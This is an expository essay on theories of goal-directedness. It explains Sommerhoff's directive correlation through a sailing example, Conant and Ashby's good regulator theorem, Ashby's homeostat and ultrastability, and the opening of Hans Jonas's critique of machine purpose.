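The definition relates four things. The earliest is the coenetic variable (from the Greek for "common"), a condition that influences both the response and the circumstances. The response and the circumstances come next, at the same time. The last is the focal condition, Sommerhoff's term for the end.

Suppose that the coenetic variable could have had any of several values, c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. Each value would have led to particular circumstances and a particular response, which gives a list of matched pairs: e₁ with r₁, e₂ with r₂, e₃ with r₃. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances, with respect to the focal condition G, if three things are true:

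1. Any change in the coenetic variable within this set would have changed both the circumstances and the response.
2. Every matched pair, including the actual one, would bring about G.
3. No mismatched pair, such as e₁ with r₂, would bring about G.

The first condition excludes luck. If a skipper picks his heading by rolling dice and happens to pick the right one, nothing connects his choice to the wind. The second requires that the end would have followed in each of the alternative cases. The third excludes cases where any response would have led to G, since the match between response and circumstances would then make no difference.

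A looser and more mathematical version appears in a paper on regulation by the engineer Roger Conant and Ashby. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, described Sommerhoff's approach as perhaps the most general one available, and said that it had withstood twenty years' scrutiny. They illustrated it with a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird comes at various angles, the wind varies, and so does the hunter's posture. These are the disturbances, and they correspond to the coenetic variable. Let φ(d) be what a disturbance d does to the bird and the gun, ρ(d) what happens in the hunter's brain, and ψ the rule by which the two together produce an outcome. The hunter is a good regulator if

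ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) is in G for every d,

where G is the set of outcomes in which the shot hits the bird. Nothing here has to be linear or continuous, and the outcomes need not even be measurable, so the formula applies as well to catching the right species of fish as to holding a temperature. It does, however, drop the first and third conditions. A hunter who always fired the same way would count as a good regulator if every pheasant flew into his line of fire.

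### A boat in a crosswind

A boat travels at 10 kilometres an hour through the water. It has to cross 10 kilometres of open water to a harbour due north, whose entrance is 200 metres wide. A west wind may push it eastward at 0, 2 or 4 kilometres an hour. At ten o'clock the skipper looks at a flag on the jetty, chooses a heading and holds it all the way across.

The wind at ten o'clock is the coenetic variable, because it affects both the skipper's choice and the drift during the crossing (assuming that the wind holds). The drift is the circumstance, the heading is the response, and arrival in the harbour is the focal condition. To cancel a drift of u kilometres an hour, the skipper has to point the boat west of north by an angle θ such that

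10 sin θ = u.

This gives headings of 0, about 12 and about 24 degrees. The table shows where the boat ends up with each combination of drift and heading.

| Eastward drift | Heading due north | 12° west of north | 24° west of north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | harbour | 2.1 km west | 4.5 km west |
| 2 km/h | 2.0 km east | harbour | 2.3 km west |
| 4 km/h | 4.0 km east | 2.0 km east | harbour |

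Of the nine pairs, only the three on the diagonal bring the boat in. A skipper who reads the flag correctly produces only these three, so his heading is directively correlated with the drift. If the entrance were 10 kilometres wide, all nine pairs would succeed. The third condition would then fail, because even a careful reading of the flag would make no difference to whether he arrived.

### What would have happened in another wind

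On a day when the drift is 2 kilometres an hour, the skipper steers 12 degrees west of north and arrives. A boat with its wheel jammed at 12 degrees would have followed the same track. The two boats differ in what would have happened under a different drift. If the drift had been 4 kilometres an hour, the skipper would have steered 24 degrees west of north and still arrived, while the jammed boat would have landed 2 kilometres east of the harbour.

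The definition relies on two kinds of counterfactual that are easy to confuse. To check the first two conditions, we imagine a different wind and let the skipper respond as he normally would. To check the third, we imagine a different wind but keep his heading fixed, which breaks the link between wind and heading. An experimenter could test the first kind by waiting for the weather to change, but for the second she would have to interfere, perhaps by showing the skipper a flag that indicates the wrong wind.

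Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, places Sommerhoff among the theorists who added mechanistic or modal constraints (those concerning what could or would happen) to a purely behavioural account. He argues that the whole family of theories needs counterfactuals. Without them, we could ascribe a goal to a system only after watching systems of that kind reach it despite various disturbances, and we could say little about goals that are seldom or never reached. Sommerhoff's second condition only partly meets this need, because it requires the actual response, as well as the merely possible ones, to bring about the end. A skipper who misreads the flag once and misses the harbour does not satisfy the condition on that crossing, although he was plainly trying to get there.

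Sommerhoff can also use counterfactuals to reply in part to Perry. The rule "12 degrees for a drift of 2" explains the heading on one day. The table also shows that the rule agrees with the geometry of the crossing over a range of winds, and this agreement is a fact about the boat and its surroundings together. Perry could accept this fact and still deny that it helps to cause the heading, since directive correlation requires only that the result would have been the same.

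### Degree

For Sommerhoff, the degree of directive correlation depends on the range of the coenetic variable over which it holds. A skipper who can match any drift up to 8 kilometres an hour has a higher degree of it than one who can manage only 4. No skipper of this boat can match a drift of 10 or more, because sin θ would have to be at least 1. At a drift of 8, the skipper has to point the boat 53 degrees away from north, and the crossing takes an hour and forty minutes instead of an hour.

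This is close to tenacity, in that it measures how large a disturbance the system can meet and still reach its end. Two systems can be ranked clearly when one range contains the other, as 0 to 8 contains 0 to 4. But suppose one skipper copes with winds up to 8 and cannot allow for currents, while another copes with winds up to 4 and currents up to 3. Neither range contains the other, so the definition alone is not enough to rank the skippers, and combining wind and current into a single number would require weighing one against the other.

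Unlike persistence, directive correlation does not require a return to course. The skipper who reads the flag sets a heading that offsets the drift from the start, so an observer would never see him blown off course and coming back. He still reaches the same end despite the disturbance. Much of what we want to call purposeful is like this, including putting on a coat before going out into the cold.

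### From seconds to generations

The definition allows the coenetic variable to occur any length of time before the events it influences. Sommerhoff used this to describe momentary adjustment, learning and evolution with the same relation. In the hunter's case, the pheasant's flight influences both his aim and the bird's later position within a second or two.

In learning, the directive correlation spans a longer time. For example, a skipper who grew up beside a strait where the current always runs east might now allow for it without thinking. The coenetic variable is the current of his boyhood, which shaped his habits and has continued into the present. Had it run west, he would have learned to allow for a westward current and would meet one today.

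In evolution the interval covers many generations. In the deserts of the American Southwest, rock pocket mice are mostly pale on sand and dark on old lava. The past colour of the ground influenced its present colour, because rock lasts. It also influenced the colour of the mice, because owls caught more of those that stood out. Pale mice on sand and dark mice on lava are the matched pairs, and going unnoticed by owls is the focal condition.

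The longer the interval, the more the correlation depends on the world staying the same. If sand blew over the lava, the mice would stay dark for many generations, matching the buried lava, whereas a skipper who looks at the flag again can adjust in a minute.

It is odd to say that a mouse's fur has a goal. Okasha says Mayr separated such features from goal-directed processes because they involve no movement. Okasha agrees, remarking that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is. Sommerhoff's relation covers both adaptation and purposeful behaviour, which helps anyone who wants to know what they have in common. But it seems too broad as a definition of purpose unless we add that the response must be something the system does.

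The evolutionary case is also a problem for the idea that a goal's origin is irrelevant. Tugby explains that theories of this kind treat goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property, one that depends on a system's organisation, not its history. A designer's intentions are therefore unnecessary, since a machine that came together by accident could still be goal-directed, and insufficient, since a weapon might pursue victims its designer never meant to harm. Tugby adds that tracing a machine's goals to its designer's intentions would explain one purpose by another.

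This works for momentary adjustment, because a skipper assembled by chance this morning could read a flag as well as anyone, but it fails for the colour of the mice. A dark mouse assembled by accident on the lava yesterday would be just as hard to see, but its colour would not depend on the ground in earlier times, so there would be no coenetic variable and no directive correlation. So, over evolutionary intervals, Sommerhoff's definition makes history part of being adapted.

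### Control without a feedback loop

The skipper who reads the flag and then holds his heading uses no negative feedback during the crossing. He would use it if he kept two marks on the far shore in line and turned the boat whenever they drifted apart. Both methods produce the diagonal of the table and satisfy the definition, so negative feedback is only one way to achieve directive correlation.

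Sommerhoff's definition resolves a difficulty that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had with the frog's strike, which they classed as purposeful although no error controls it once it has begun. The fly's position when the frog sees it influences both the direction of the tongue and where the fly will be an instant later. If the fly had been further to the left, the tongue would have gone further to the left and caught it there, so the strike shows directive correlation however fast it is. The hunter's shot and the thrown stone also qualify, since the definition does not require anything to correct the movement after it has started.

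Conant and Ashby illustrated the contrast with a cow. An error-controlled centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet if someone puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, they wrote, the temperature in the brain rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body reacts before the blood can cool. They concluded that the error-controlled reflex acts only as a reserve.

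They went on to call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because an error-controlled regulator detects a disturbance only through the error it causes, so some error must always occur. A regulator that detects the cause directly can in principle be perfect. The steering engine fits this argument, since its error never quite vanishes. A controller that also adds up past errors can remove the lasting deviation under a steady load, but a new load still has to move the tiller before the controller can correct for it.

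But "inferior" is too strong outside the conditions Conant and Ashby had in mind, because a regulator that responds to causes can offset only the causes it detects. Suppose an unsuspected current of 1 kilometre an hour runs east on the day the drift is 2 kilometres an hour. The skipper who read the flag and held 12 degrees ends up almost a kilometre east of the harbour. The skipper with the two marks sees them separate and turns further west, without needing to know whether wind, current or a bent rudder is the cause. Feedback leaves a small error but copes with disturbances that nobody foresaw, which may matter more for tenacity in an unfamiliar environment than a perfect record in a familiar one.

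### A model of the wind

If a response has to match circumstances over a whole range, the system producing it must in some way reflect those circumstances. Conant and Ashby tried to prove this. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is low when one outcome is very likely, and zero when it is certain. The best regulator is the one that makes H(Z) as small as possible.

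Suppose that in a given wind a skipper sometimes chooses a heading that leads to one outcome and sometimes a heading that leads to another. He could lower the entropy by shifting his choices toward whichever outcome is more common overall, so the best possible skipper gets a single outcome in each wind. If several headings produce that outcome, he can keep one and drop the rest without making the results more scattered. His heading is then a function of the wind, and in our example the function sends 0 to 0 degrees, 2 to 12 degrees and 4 to 24 degrees. Conant and Ashby called such a function a model, and concluded that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates.

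The proof is sound, but it uses "model" in a very weak sense. A card with three lines of figures would count as a model, and if one heading suited every wind, the function from wind to heading would be constant. The regulator also models the wind, not the harbour. Directive correlation therefore requires less than the intentional view of purpose does, because a system could vary its response with the circumstances without representing its end.

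### Excluding mechanical compensation

However far someone pushes down one end of a seesaw, the other end rises and the middle of the plank stays at the same height. The two ends vary together because the push is their common cause, but nobody would say that one end rises in order to keep the middle at that height.

Sommerhoff excluded such cases by requiring that the response and the circumstances be independent of each other apart from their link through the coenetic variable. For the boat, all nine pairs in the table are physically possible, and only the skipper's attention to the flag prevents the six bad ones. On a rigid seesaw, mismatched pairs cannot occur, since both ends cannot go up at once. Nagel adopted this requirement and named it orthogonality. Okasha finds it somewhat obscure, but explains that it is meant to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. How well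 it does so depends on what "possible" means, because once the skipper has seen the flag, his nervous system may determine his response as strictly as the position of one end of the seesaw determines the position of the other.

Sommerhoff presented directive correlation again in *Systems Thinking* (1969), an anthology edited by the social scientist Fred Emery, and based a book about the brain, *Logic of the Living Brain* (1974), on it. Emery later extended the idea beyond biology. According to *Fifty Years On* (2026), in 1977 he defined an organisation's social environment as an extended field of directive correlations, which allowed more precise and quantitative analysis than his earlier scheme.

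McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, traces his own theory to Sommerhoff and Nagel and notes that both wanted necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal. He takes from them only persistence and plasticity, which he treats as signature behaviours of goal-directed things. Sommerhoff instead offered a definition, so any system that meets his conditions has a goal.

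### What fixes the end, and whose end it is

A response is directively correlated with its circumstances only with respect to some focal condition, which the definition does not specify. Observation can narrow the choice. *Final models* (2023) uses the example of someone who turns the heating on and off as the weather changes, in a house that may be cold, warm or hot. If the person wants the house to be warm, the heating will be on in bad weather and off in good. If the person wants only to avoid being hot, the heating will never be on in good weather but may be on or off in bad. If the person wants only to avoid being cold, the heating will always be on in bad weather. If the person cares only about the bill, the heating will not depend on the weather. Seeing the heating on during one sunny day is enough to rule out the first explanation.

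Some ends are harder to separate because they normally occur together. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, and that experiments with artificial light can establish this. He thought the function of the behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply constant, although Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely avoiding predators. In a natural lake, the plankton's depth may be directively correlated with the time of day with respect to both constant light and safety from predators. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the light with a lamp while leaving the predators where they are. She then learns which quantity the plankton track, but she still has to decide whether it is their end or only their means of staying alive.

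Conant and Ashby's entropy measure leaves out the end being pursued. If one skipper steered his boat onto the same rock in every wind and another always reached the harbour, the outcomes would have zero entropy in both cases, so by that measure the two are equally successful regulators. Only G, the set of good outcomes, distinguishes them, and Conant and Ashby took G as given.

The definition also does not specify whose end it is. In the earlier example, a torpedo's clockwork rudder follows a course preset by an officer. The ship's position and speed when he calculates the course influence both the course he sets and where the ship will be when the torpedo arrives. If the ship had been further north, he would have set a course further north. The torpedo's path is therefore directively correlated with the ship's position, with respect to a hit. We would naturally attribute the purpose to the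 officer, but the definition applies to the officer, the torpedo and the ship as one physical system and does not assign the purpose to any part of it. One could add the requirement that the link between coenetic variable and response run entirely inside whatever has the purpose. That would exclude the clockwork torpedo and include the homing one, which would still not satisfy Jonas.

Ashby returned to the concept several times in his private journal. An index to the journal, ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, lists entries between 1958 and 1963 in which he rewrote the concept in set theory and in algebra. In a 1961 entry headed "need for goal", he remarked that people often forget that planning must have a goal. In another entry that year, he considered how to get from simple equilibrium to directive correlation.

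## Ashby: goal-seeking as stability and the search for new ways to stay stable

Ashby had started from equilibrium nine years before that journal entry, in *Design for a Brain*. He accepted that the brain works like a machine and that animals learn, and he wanted to know how both could be true. His standard example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time and may stalk it, sniff at it or walk almost into it. Later the kitten sits close enough to keep warm without being burned. Something in its brain has changed, and Ashby asked why such changes are usually for the better. He answered by treating goal-seeking as a kind of stability, and then described a machine that can lose its stability and find it again.

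Ashby revised the book for a second edition in 1960 and added the subtitle *The origin of adaptive behaviour*. He kept the central ideas but changed some of the vocabulary. In 1952 he called a system "absolute" if its present state fixes what it does next, and by 1960 he called it "state-determined".

### Fields and regions

Suppose we describe a system by a few measurable quantities, such as the position and speed of a pendulum. Their values at one moment are the system's state. If we release the system from some state, it passes through a series of others, which Ashby called a line of behaviour. The field is the set of these lines, one from each possible starting state. It is like a chart of currents that shows where a boat would drift from any point.

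Ashby imagined a ball halfway down the side of a ridge, rolling toward a trough. We might call the ball unstable because it has left the ridge, or stable because it is approaching the trough. He concluded that stability is a property of the field rather than the ball. The field's lines spread out from the ridge and run together at the trough.

Ashby's exact definition depends on a region that the observer marks out. A line of behaviour that starts inside the region is stable if it never leaves, and the field is stable within the region if every line that starts there is stable. For example, suppose someone warms a thermostatic bath from its set temperature of 37°C to 40°C, and the bath then cools to 36°C before settling. Its behaviour is stable within the region from 36 to 40°C, but not within the region from 36.5 to 40°C. If someone had fitted a part the wrong way round, so that warmth turned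 up the heating, we could not set a limit on the temperature without knowing details such as the melting point of the solder.

Staying within a region is not enough for persistence. A ball at rest on a level table never leaves the region around it, so it technically meets the definition of stability, but a push moves it to a new place and nothing brings it back. Ashby set such neutral cases aside and described goal-seeking in terms of systems that return after a disturbance.

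He also insisted that stability belongs to a whole system, not to its parts. Two stable devices may form an unstable system when joined, and two unstable devices may form a stable one. An animal's stability usually depends on its surroundings as well, since sweating cools the body only if the air can take up more moisture. Like Sommerhoff's definition, the field therefore leaves open whether a goal belongs to the animal alone or to the animal and its environment together.

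### The pendulum

In section 4/14, Ashby pointed out that when something displaces a stable system from its resting state, the system's next movement is suited to that particular displacement and brings it back. He noted that an ordinary pendulum does this, although some people had thought such matching intelligent and peculiar to living things. When the bob is pulled to the right, a force develops to the left, and vice versa. A medieval scientist, he wrote, would have said that the pendulum seeks the centre. Ashby did not object to this way of speaking, and allowed that the behaviour of any stable system "may be described as 'goal-seeking'".

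The mathematics supports him up to a point. If a bob of mass m hangs on a string of length L, and x is a small displacement to one side, the force on the bob is approximately

F = −(mg/L)x

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the steering engine described earlier, the push on the tiller was −k times its deviation. The two expressions have the same form, so the form alone cannot show that one device has a goal and the other does not. The devices do differ in their supply of energy. The engine draws on steam to oppose the load, whereas the pendulum returns only the energy that somebody put into it by lifting it. Perry would have excluded the pendulum for that reason. Ashby said that he would mostly be concerned with systems that have plenty of free energy, but he did not make this a condition of goal-seeking.

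Counting a pendulum as goal-seeking may be questionable, but Ashby did so to make goal-seeking less mysterious before turning to more complicated cases. One was an automatic anti-aircraft gun that receives radar echoes from both the target and its own bursting shells, and adjusts its aim to bring the two together. He thought its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a gun with a human crew, since both use their errors to improve the next shot.

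Ashby also had a reply to James's contrast between the frog and the air bubbles under an inverted jar, though he did not present it as one. The frog has to move away from the surface to reach it. Ashby described a stable system that does something similar. One of its variables goes past its resting value, stays there while another variable changes, and only then returns. An onlooker who thought the system was alive might credit it with foresight, but it takes the detour only because the shape of its parts prevents a direct return. So a detour does not prove that a system has a mind. However, the detour must already be part of the field. If a new obstacle changes the field, an ordinary stable system may no longer return, so Ashby needed something more to explain the kitten.

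In the summary of the 1960 second edition, Ashby made a larger claim for stability. He wrote that all isolated state-determined systems go toward states of equilibrium, wherever they start. An admiring online notebook, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, points out that this is an overstatement, because some chaotic systems that lose no energy can wander through almost all the states open to them without settling. Goal-seeking is therefore not universal, even in Ashby's broad sense.

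### Essential variables

The kitten's new behaviour is both stable and better for the kitten. To define "better" without relying on an experimenter's opinion, Ashby introduced essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. If a man's systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die, whereas a change in his hair length from four inches to one is trivial. Essential variables are also closely linked. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its temperature falls to that of the room and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

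Ashby thought that an observer could identify the essential variables without knowing in advance what life is. The observer displaces each variable in turn in members of the species and sees whether the animal recovers or the deviation grows until the animal has become something very different. He admitted that this gives only a rough order of importance, which was all he needed. Survival then means that no essential variable goes outside its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits.

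Ashby's first example was blood sugar. Its concentration should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and below that range the tissues lose their main source of energy. When it drops below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose. The animal also grows hungry and eats. When the concentration rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin remove glucose from the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys also pass the excess into the urine. These activities differ greatly, but they all reduce fluctuations in blood sugar.

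Ashby applied the same criterion to learned behaviour. An experienced cat moves back when the fire burns fiercely, moves closer when it burns low, and gets out of the way if a red-hot coal falls out. It keeps its skin temperature within limits, which the inexperienced kitten failed to do. Ashby also applied the criterion to the parts of a motor car. The roof keeps the driver's skin dry, the springs reduce the stress on his bones, and the brakes prevent the much greater stress of a collision. He thought McDougall's guinea pig, running back to its hole, was as clear an example of stability as anyone could have chosen.

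Adaptive behaviour is a narrower category than goal-seeking. A pendulum pinned to one side is still a pendulum and will swing again when released, but an animal dies if its essential variables stay far outside their limits. Essential variables therefore connect some goals to the continued existence of the system that has them, which stability alone does not do.

### How an ultrastable system changes itself

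A pendulum 40 centimetres long has a different field from one 60 centimetres long. Length is a parameter, a quantity that stays constant while the system moves but determines how it moves. Ashby argued that a system can switch from one regular way of behaving to another only if some parameter has changed. No one adjusts the kitten's brain from outside, so the changes must come from within it.

Ashby supposed that the relevant quantities are step-functions, which stay constant for a time and then jump to a new value. The resistance of an electric fuse, for example, stays low until the current reaches a certain strength and then becomes very high. He called the conditions that trigger a jump critical states. An ultrastable system has many step-functions, and in an animal their critical states lie near the limits of the essential variables.

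The psychologist O. H. Mowrer had put rats in a box with an electrified metal floor and a pedal that turned off the current. On Ashby's account, the following happens to a rat in the box:

1. The shocks drive the excitation in the rat's brain beyond its normal limits, to a critical state.
2. A step-function in the brain jumps, which changes how the rat responds to a shock.
3. The rat behaves in the new way, perhaps by biting the floor. If the shocks go on, so does the excitation, and another step-function jumps.
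4. Eventually a jump makes the rat respond by pressing the pedal. The shocks stop, the excitation subsides and no more step-functions jump, so the rat keeps this response.

Each jump only has to differ from the last, not improve on it, because the process discards every response that leaves the excitation high and keeps the first that brings it down. Ashby compared this to natural selection, with ways of behaving in place of organisms.

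He found the same pattern in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist H. S. Jennings had studied. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains at it, *Stentor* bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it reversed the beating of its cilia to drive them off, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Jennings had recognised that aimless changes can lead to adaptation if something rejects the bad ones and retains the good. Ashby added a physical reason why the bad ones should be rejected. *Stentor* doesn't fully fit his definition of trial and error, though, because it usually went through these reactions in the same order, from mild to drastic, and the definition requires each trial to have no special relation to the one before.

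Ashby thought he could show that organisms must be ultrastable. Suppose a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next. Something must have stayed constant through the first day, changed overnight, and then stayed constant again, which is how a step-function behaves. This is a good argument that something jumped, but it does not show that a threatened essential variable caused the jump. To conclude that, Ashby had to assume that the animal adapts by trial and error. He also conceded that there was almost no direct evidence of step-functions in living organisms.

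### The homeostat

Ashby built a working machine, the homeostat, which he completed in March 1948, according to Battle in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. In *The Homeostat*, the second edition's chapter on the machine, Ashby explained that he built it to display interesting properties of ultrastable systems that one would not at first suspect.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. As the magnet turns, the wire picks up a different voltage, and the unit sends out a current roughly proportional to how far the magnet has turned from its central position. This current goes to coils around the other three magnets and turns them, and their currents turn the first magnet. Every current passes through controls that set its direction and strength. With some settings,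 the magnets move to the centre and resist being displaced. With others, their movements reinforce one another and the magnets swing out to the side.

Ashby could set these controls by hand or leave some of them to four selector switches, one in each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations. He took the values at these positions from a published table of random numbers so that he could not build in the right answers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed, and the unit's switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

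The simplest experiment used one unit that fed its current back to itself. Battle gives the general equation of the machine, which for a single unit becomes

d²x/dt² = hax − j(dx/dt).

Here x is the angle of the magnet, a is the value at the switch's present position, and h and j are positive constants for the strength of the coil and the drag of the water. The current pushes the magnet back toward the centre if a is negative and further away if a is positive.

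Ashby started with a stable setting and reversed the connection, which in effect changed the sign of a. The magnet swung past its limit, the switch moved one position, and the new value happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, the next three positions failed and the fourth worked. In an experiment with two units, he reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. The switch in unit 1 then moved to a value that reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, so the loop again opposed disturbances.

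The most telling trial used a complication Ashby thought of only after building the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again because the new settings had depended on the fibre.

### A constant end with changing means

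Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If an engineer connects the pilot correctly to the ailerons, the hinged flaps that make an aircraft roll, it levels the aircraft after every gust. If he connects it backwards, it makes each roll worse until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat connected backwards would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll passed a set limit, the homeostat's switches would begin to move until they reached a setting that brought the aircraft level and kept it there.

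An ultrastable system can thus change its means while keeping its end, whereas an ordinary stable system has only one means. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) describes this as a difference between two kinds of disturbance: frequent small impulses that push a system's variables about, and occasional lasting changes that alter its parameters. A thermostat can cope with a draught. An ultrastable system can also cope with some changes that would make a thermostat's response drive the temperature further from its setting. This makes the system much more tenacious, and no one has to list the possible changes beforehand, as the glass fibre showed.

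This also brings the homeostat closer to what Perry wanted, which was for an act's result to help explain why the act occurs. A setting of the homeostat lasts only if it keeps the magnets near the centre, so its result helps explain why it is still there. The homeostat also adds to Tolman's early account, which left the mechanism of his "determining adjustment" open. The corresponding part in the homeostat is a relay, and anyone can check whether it is closed.

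Perry might object that the homeostat as a whole still follows a constant rule, and Ashby agreed that it does. If we count the four switch positions as variables along with the four magnets, the system has a single permanent field, like any thermostat. It seems to change its rule only to someone who watches the magnets and ignores the switches. But if the brain is a machine, the same is true of a kitten that learns. The objection would therefore rule out the kitten as well as the homeostat, even though Perry drew his examples of genuine purpose from learning.

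Ashby acknowledged three weaknesses in the homeostat. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it usually loses the first adaptation and has to start over. Unlike a puppy growing steadier on its legs, it does not improve gradually before it succeeds. And it can change only when a variable approaches its limit, so if its magnets passed through a harmless-looking position that released a powerful spring, it would do nothing to avoid that position. Ashby pointed out that living things share this last weakness, which is why traps can catch them.

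### The time a search takes

The worst difficulty is time. Suppose, as Ashby did, that a new field has one chance in ten of being stable in a given environment, and that a system takes a second on average to find one that is. If a single field has to suit N environments, and the chances are independent, the average time is

t = 10ᴺ/10 seconds.

For three environments this is 100 seconds. For twenty it is about 3,200 million centuries.

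The number of variables has a similar effect. Suppose each of N variables has a probability p of becoming stable in any second. If they must all become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds. If they can become stable one after another and stay stable, the average wait is N/p seconds. The table shows the results when p is 1/2.

| Number of variables | All at once | One after another |
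|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 40 seconds |
| 30 | 34 years | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | 33 minutes |

(Ashby gives about 8 minutes for the last entry, apparently because he divided 1,000 by two instead of multiplying. This does not affect his argument.) If the thousand variables could all search separately at the same time, they would need only about 11 seconds.

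A brain with ten billion nerve cells therefore cannot work like a large homeostat in which everything affects everything else. Ashby proposed dividing the system into parts that can adapt separately. He cited an experiment in which a sea anemone learned to refuse meat-soaked paper on one side of its mouth but kept accepting it on the other. Complete separation would also fail, because the parts of an animal often have to work together. He spent the rest of the book on systems whose parts are connected at some times and independent at others.

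Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated a robot based on Ashby's suggestion of a homeostat that moves about in search of bright light. The robot took longer to reach equilibrium with more units and less time with fewer connections between them, which matches the direction of the effect Ashby described. A browser version, *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat* (2014), has two units that affect each other only through the environment. The user can swap the robot's two eyes and see whether it adapts again.

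Battle then built a physical robot with two motors, four light sensors and the same pair of separate units. Every three seconds it checked whether the light had fallen below a set level or a motor had reached its limit, and if so it chose new connections at random. If a set of connections lasted a minute, he counted it as stable. The robot found many stable solutions, but in many of them it spun on the spot. He called these "degenerate", because staying put is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. In the solution he analysed, the robot drove backwards around the lamp about once every seven seconds. This is only one case, and a separate routine helped the robot by returning it to a fixed distance from the lamp whenever it strayed too far.

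### Who or what sets the limits

The limits Battle set required only enough light and motors that did not jam, so spinning on the spot met them as well as orbiting did, though he may have hoped for a robot that headed for the light. An ultrastable system searches for any behaviour that keeps it within its limits, so those limits determine its goal, whatever its builder intended.

Ashby showed that that end is easy to change. Suppose an ultrastable system must keep a signal between 0 and 10, and the signal is 5a − 20, where a is a quantity in its surroundings. The system will settle on behaviour that keeps a between 4 and 6. If someone changes the signal to 5a + 5, it will settle on behaviour that keeps a between −1 and 1. It searches the same way in both cases, and only the target changes. Similarly, a machine that seeks bright light through a red filter will seek red places, and if someone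 fits a green filter instead, it will seek green ones.

Ashby chose the homeostat's 45-degree limit when he wired the relay, but he thought natural selection had set the limits in animals. The genes are too few to specify every connection in a large brain. They only have to provide the step-functions and relate the critical states of those functions to the limits of the essential variables, and the animal can then find its own way of staying within the limits. The search works the same way wherever the limits come from, just as a feedback loop works the same way wherever its set point comes from.

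But a cat soon dies if its temperature stays far outside its limits, while nothing happens to a homeostat whose magnets stay outside theirs, at 60 degrees, except that its switches keep turning. Enactive critics, who hold a version of intrinsic grounding, base their objection to Ashby on this difference.

The difference is not sharp, because even in an animal a threat to survival does not trigger the search directly. Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby had already partly answered this by placing the critical states inside the lethal limits, so that an animal begins to change its behaviour while it still has time. The animal is therefore responding only to a warning of danger, and the warning can fail. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who had never felt pain. As a small child she had crawled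 over rocks until her knees were raw, and her mother had found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. Her tissues were as vulnerable as anyone's, but damage to them did not change her behaviour.

Di Paolo's own robots show that the trigger for change can be very different from the end that the change restores. He used simulated selection to produce robots that approached a light and also kept the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. When he swapped the left and right sensors, this activity went out of bounds and the connections between neurons began to change, and eventually the robots approached the light again. The bounds applied only to neural activity, so the robots presumably recovered their approach to the light because selection had tied it to staying within those bounds.

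### Archimedes and the soldier

Ashby saw that survival might be too narrow a standard. When the Romans took Syracuse in 212 BC, a soldier killed the mathematician Archimedes, who in the best-known version of the story was absorbed in a diagram and would not leave it. Ashby asked whether we must say that the soldier's behaviour was better adapted than that of Archimedes. The definition seems to imply that it was, because the soldier's essential variables stayed within their limits that day and those of Archimedes did not.

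Ashby replied only that the question was not easy and that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. He had little doubt that survival was the right measure for them, once he had set aside behaviour that preserves the species. This exception is large even among simple animals, since a parent may go hungry to feed its young.

The answer may matter less than it seems, because Ashby was defining adaptive behaviour, not purpose. Archimedes' refusal to leave his diagram was plainly purposeful, even though it was badly adapted. It would also count as goal-seeking in the sense of section 4/14 if he went back to the problem after each interruption. Ultrastability doesn't require the limits to protect anyone's life either. If an unsolved problem disturbed Archimedes as hunger disturbs a kitten, he could have tried one method after another until the disturbance stopped, and the search would have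 worked the same way even though the problem was of no use to his body.

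## The opposing view: a purpose must be the system's own

An ultrastable system searches the same way whether its limits keep an animal alive or an engineer picked them for convenience. Critics take this as a sign that cybernetics has left something out. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger, argued this in a 1953 article, reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). His targets were the feedback machines of Wiener and his colleagues, but later writers have raised similar objections against Ashby.

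### Serving a purpose and having one

Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, reconstructs Jonas's main argument as a thought experiment in which a woman pilots a torpedo toward a ship. The purpose is hers, and the torpedo is her instrument. A regulator then replaces her, taking signals from the sensors and moving the rudder. The regulator is a mechanical part with no more purpose than the propeller. Jonas also thought it made no sense to say that the purpose had passed to the torpedo as a whole, which still serves somebody's purpose but has none of its own. When Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called such a torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", they meant only that it steers itself.

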